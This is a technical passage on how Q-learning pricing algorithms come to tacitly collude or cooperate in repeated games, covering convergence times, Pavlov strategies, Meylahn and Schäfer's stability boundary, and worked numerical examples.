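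The practical risk also depends on how quickly the algorithms learn to collude. At middling learning and exploration rates, Calvano and colleagues' learners needed an average of 850,000 rounds to settle, about 590 days at one price change a minute. Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel argue in *Artificial Collusion* that Q-learning can find collusive equilibria only on timescales too long to matter for the firm's objective. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, found that a newer type of algorithm can reach collusion within 50,000 rounds. Punishments made one-round deviations unprofitable in 36% of his simulations, and in the rest a deviation typically gained only hundredths of a percent.

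In theory, high prices can also emerge among more than two firms. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) derives conditions under which high prices persist among any number of Q-learners with limited experimentation. It also derives a lower bound on the probability that such prices emerge.

### Cooperation without memory

Learners without memory cannot reward or punish, so mutual defection is their only equilibrium. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) nevertheless found that they can alternate between cooperation and defection in the prisoner's dilemma. Calvano and colleagues explain that this happens when a learner's two Q-values stay so close that small changes keep reversing their order. While a learner mostly defects, its Q-value for defecting falls quickly, but its Q-value for cooperating hardly changes because the learner rarely updates it.

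In the example below, the payoffs are again 3.8, 3.6, 2 and 1.8, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0. Both learners start by cooperating, and the first learner explores by defecting in round 1. Each pair of Q-values lists the value of cooperating and then the value of defecting, both before the round is played.

| Round | First learner's values | Second learner's values | Moves | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
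| 1 | 3.60 and 3.59 | 3.60 and 3.59 | D, C | 3.8, 1.8 |
| 2 | 3.60 and 3.61 | 3.42 and 3.59 | D, D | 2, 2 |
| 3 | 3.60 and 3.45 | 3.42 and 3.43 | C, D | 1.8, 3.8 |
| 4 | 3.42 and 3.45 | 3.42 and 3.47 | D, D | 2, 2 |
| 5 | 3.42 and 3.30 | 3.42 and 3.32 | C, C | 3.6, 3.6 |

The exploratory defection raises the first learner's Q-value for defecting and lowers the second's Q-value for cooperating, so both defect in round 2. Mutual defection then lowers both learners' Q-values for defecting. By round 5 the two learners' Q-values are nearly the same again, and they return to cooperation together. If the second learner had kept cooperating, the first would have gone on earning 3.8 by defecting.

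Cooperation here depends on high Q-values, limited exploration and small updates, whereas Waltman and Kaymak's theorem sets the learning rate α to 1. In Banchio and Mantegazza's model, learners that explore more or start from neutral values learn to defect.

This kind of partial cooperation can last a long time without being permanent. Dolgopolov (2024) and Xu and Zhao analysed learners without memory using stochastic stability, a method for finding which outcomes take up almost all the time in the long run when disturbances are rare. Using this method, Xu and Zhao found that only mutual defection is stable.

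### How chance can lead separate learners to Pavlov

Learners that remember one round can reach a cooperative equilibrium, but two learners trained separately have to start cooperating at about the same time. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) found that random fluctuations in learning can help them cooperate. They studied a batched version of Q-learning, in which a learner gathers experience over several rounds before it updates its values.

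In ordinary Q-learning, chance can have the same effect as a shared table. With payoffs T = 1, R = 0.8, P = 0.1 and S = 0, two learners that always defect each value defecting after mutual defection 0.1 more than cooperating, if exploration is rare enough to ignore. If both then happen to explore by cooperating in the same round, each gets 0.8 instead of the 0 it would get by cooperating alone. With α = 0.2, this raises each learner's value for cooperating by 0.16, which is more than the gap of 0.1, so both start cooperating after mutual defection. Further coincidences after mutual cooperation can complete the change to Pavlov.

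If each learner chooses at random in 10% of rounds, two defectors both cooperate about once in 400 rounds, or thousands of times over millions of rounds. But chance can also lead learners away from Pavlov, so the long-run level of cooperation depends on whether defection or Pavlov is harder to leave.

Zheng and colleagues review simulations in which two Q-learners sustained cooperation by playing Pavlov. The payoffs were 1.2, 1, 0 and −0.2, and the learners chose at random in 1% of rounds. Cooperation was high when α was low, so that learners kept past experience, and γ was high, so that they gave weight to later payoffs. It was moderate when both were low, and defection prevailed when learners gave too little weight to experience. The two players' payoffs were nearly equal, except at settings near the borders between these outcomes.

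### The share of time spent cooperating

Most studies of pricing algorithms reduce exploration over time and then examine the behavior the learners settle into. Meylahn and Schäfer instead kept the learning and exploration rates constant, because a firm may want its algorithm to keep adapting to a changing market. They measured the share of time the learners spend in each pair of strategies.

Meylahn and Schäfer's two separate learners remember one round, which allows 256 pairs of greedy strategies. They tracked five pairs in which both players use the same strategy: always defect, grim trigger, Pavlov, always cooperate and lose-shift. The first three are the only strategies that can be best replies to themselves. The other two appeared often in early simulations, mostly when the payoff for mutual cooperation (R) was close to the payoff for defecting against a cooperator (T). On average,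 the learners spent 77% to 90% of the time in one of these five pairs, depending on the learning and exploration rates.

Meylahn and Schäfer predict which strategy will dominate by comparing how easily chance can overturn always defect and Pavlov. For each strategy, they calculate the gap between the Q-values of cooperating and defecting in every state when both players use it. The strategy is most vulnerable in the state with the smallest gap, because the learner switches actions there after a smaller change in Q-values than in any other state.

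Without exploration, the calculation is short:

1. If both players always defect, cooperating once costs P − S and changes nothing later. The gap is P − S in every state.
2. If both play Pavlov, the smallest gap is after CC or DD. It is what a player loses by defecting there once, R − T + γ(R − P).
3. The Pavlov gap is larger when γ exceeds (T − R + P − S)/(R − P).

Pavlov is an equilibrium once γ exceeds (T − R)/(R − P), but γ must be higher still for Pavlov to be more stable than always defect. Between these two thresholds, Pavlov can sustain itself, though chance should overturn it more easily than it overturns always defect.

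With an exploration rate of ε, the boundary becomes

γ = 2(T + P − R − S) / {(1 − ε)[2(R − P) − ε(T + R − P − S)]}

Here ε is the probability of choosing an action at random. For T = 1, R = 0.8, P = 0.1, S = 0 and ε = 0.1, the numerator is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. The denominator is 0.9 × (1.4 − 0.17) = 1.107, so the boundary is at γ = 0.54. The next table gives the smallest gap for each strategy in this example.

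| γ | Always defect | Pavlov | Predicted to dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.105 | 0.054 | Defection |
| 0.55 | 0.105 | 0.109 | Cooperation |
| 0.65 | 0.105 | 0.165 | Cooperation |
| 0.85 | 0.105 | 0.275 | Cooperation |

Pavlov is already an equilibrium at γ = 0.45 because its gap is positive, but that gap is only about half the gap for always defect.

With the conventional payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the boundary is 1.5 without exploration and about 2.02 at ε = 0.1. No discount factor below 1 can reach either value, so the rule predicts that defection will dominate. If T is 4, Pavlov can be an equilibrium, but the boundary without exploration is 1, so Pavlov is never more stable than defection.

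The boundary may also help explain why no run in Bertrand and colleagues' experiments reached cooperation when each player departed from its greedy action in 20% of rounds, although Pavlov was still an equilibrium. That rate corresponds to ε = 0.4 in Meylahn and Schäfer's definition. With the experiments' payoffs, this puts the boundary at a γ of about 0.76, above the 0.6 used in the experiments. Pavlov's gap is 0.12, smaller than the 0.2 for always defect. The comparison is only suggestive, because the players shared a Q-table and the runs lasted 2,000 rounds.

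### How well the boundary predicts cooperation

Meylahn and Schäfer tested the boundary on 13,680 combinations of payoffs, γ, α and ε. They fixed T at 1 and S at 0 and varied R from 0.525 to 0.975 and P from 0.025 to 0.5. They set γ to 0.55, 0.65, 0.75 or 0.85, and α and ε each to 0.1, 0.15 or 0.2. For every combination, they ran ten simulations of 200 million rounds from different starting conditions.

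They counted a result as cooperative if Pavlov, always cooperate and lose-shift together took up more than half of the time spent in the five tracked pairs. They scored the predictions with macro F1, which reflects both how many predictions of each outcome are correct and how many cases of each outcome the rule identifies. A perfect rule scores 1, and a rule that always predicts the same outcome scores at most 0.5. The boundary scored between 0.85 and 0.95 overall. Moving it in either direction lowered the score, which suggests the formula puts it in about the right place.

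This is impressive for a formula that compares only two gaps. It leaves out α and the size of the random fluctuations, and it was less accurate at high γ. The border between cooperation and defection was also curved in the simulations, whereas the formula makes it a straight line for any given γ and ε.

The score depends on what counts as cooperation. Meylahn and Schäfer count lose-shift as cooperative, although lose-shift players cooperate only every other round if neither explores. When they looked at the players' moves instead, the boundary scored about 0.95 at predicting whether mutual defection would take up more than half of all rounds, but only 0.6 to 0.7 at predicting whether mutual cooperation would.

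In many of the remaining rounds, one player defected while the other cooperated. Over a whole run, each player was the defector in about half of these rounds, so neither exploited the other overall. Grim trigger almost never appeared, although it can be a best reply to itself.

### When starting values stop mattering

Of the ten starting conditions, one was optimistic, with every Q-value at the highest possible level, and one was pessimistic, with every Q-value at the lowest. Three used the correct Q-values for always defect, grim trigger and Pavlov, and five were random. Q-learning theory gives reason to expect the same result from all ten if exploration never stops.

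With constant exploration, any finite sequence of moves can happen by chance. An opponent may therefore behave for a while as if it followed any given strategy, and if α is small enough, the learner may learn the best reply to that strategy. Meylahn and Schäfer use this to prove that the learners keep returning to every pair of strategies in which each is a best reply to some strategy. Based on the proof, they conjecture that the shares of time approach one long-run distribution whatever the starting values.

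The proof also requires a much lower learning rate than the simulations used. Its formula caps α below 0.0004 even at γ = 0.55, the lowest γ in the main simulations. The evidence that starting values lose their influence at ordinary learning rates therefore comes from the simulations.

To find where this happens, Meylahn and Schäfer varied α and ε from 0.01 to 0.2 and γ from 0.65 to 0.85. For each combination, they chose payoffs at which always defect, grim trigger and Pavlov are all equilibria. They considered the starting values to no longer matter if, after 200 million rounds, the share of time in each tracked pair differed by less than five percentage points between any two starting conditions.

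This held reliably when both α and ε were between 0.1 and 0.2, especially at lower γ. At γ = 0.85 it was less certain, and the combinations with α and ε closest to 0.1 were borderline. At lower rates, differences could persist to the end of the run. More exploration could offset a low learning rate, and a higher learning rate could offset low exploration.

For learners at these high rates, how much of the time they cooperate in the long run depends on the payoffs, γ and the rates themselves. An optimistic start may bring cooperation sooner but cannot change that long-run share. Learners that start with Pavlov's Q-values will eventually defect most of the time if the conditions favour defection, and even learners that start out always defecting will eventually leave mutual defection if the conditions favour cooperation.

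Starting values can still matter for a very long time when learners explore little. Bertrand and colleagues' main experiment with exploration used α = 0.1 and a 1% chance of departing from the greedy action. That is ε = 0.02 in Meylahn and Schäfer's definition, well below the range in which starting values reliably lost their influence. When exploration fades to zero, learners can keep whatever strategy they have when it stops, so the argument for a single long-run distribution no longer applies. Even at high constant exploration rates, the simulations show only what happens by 200 million rounds, which would take about 380 years at one round a minute.
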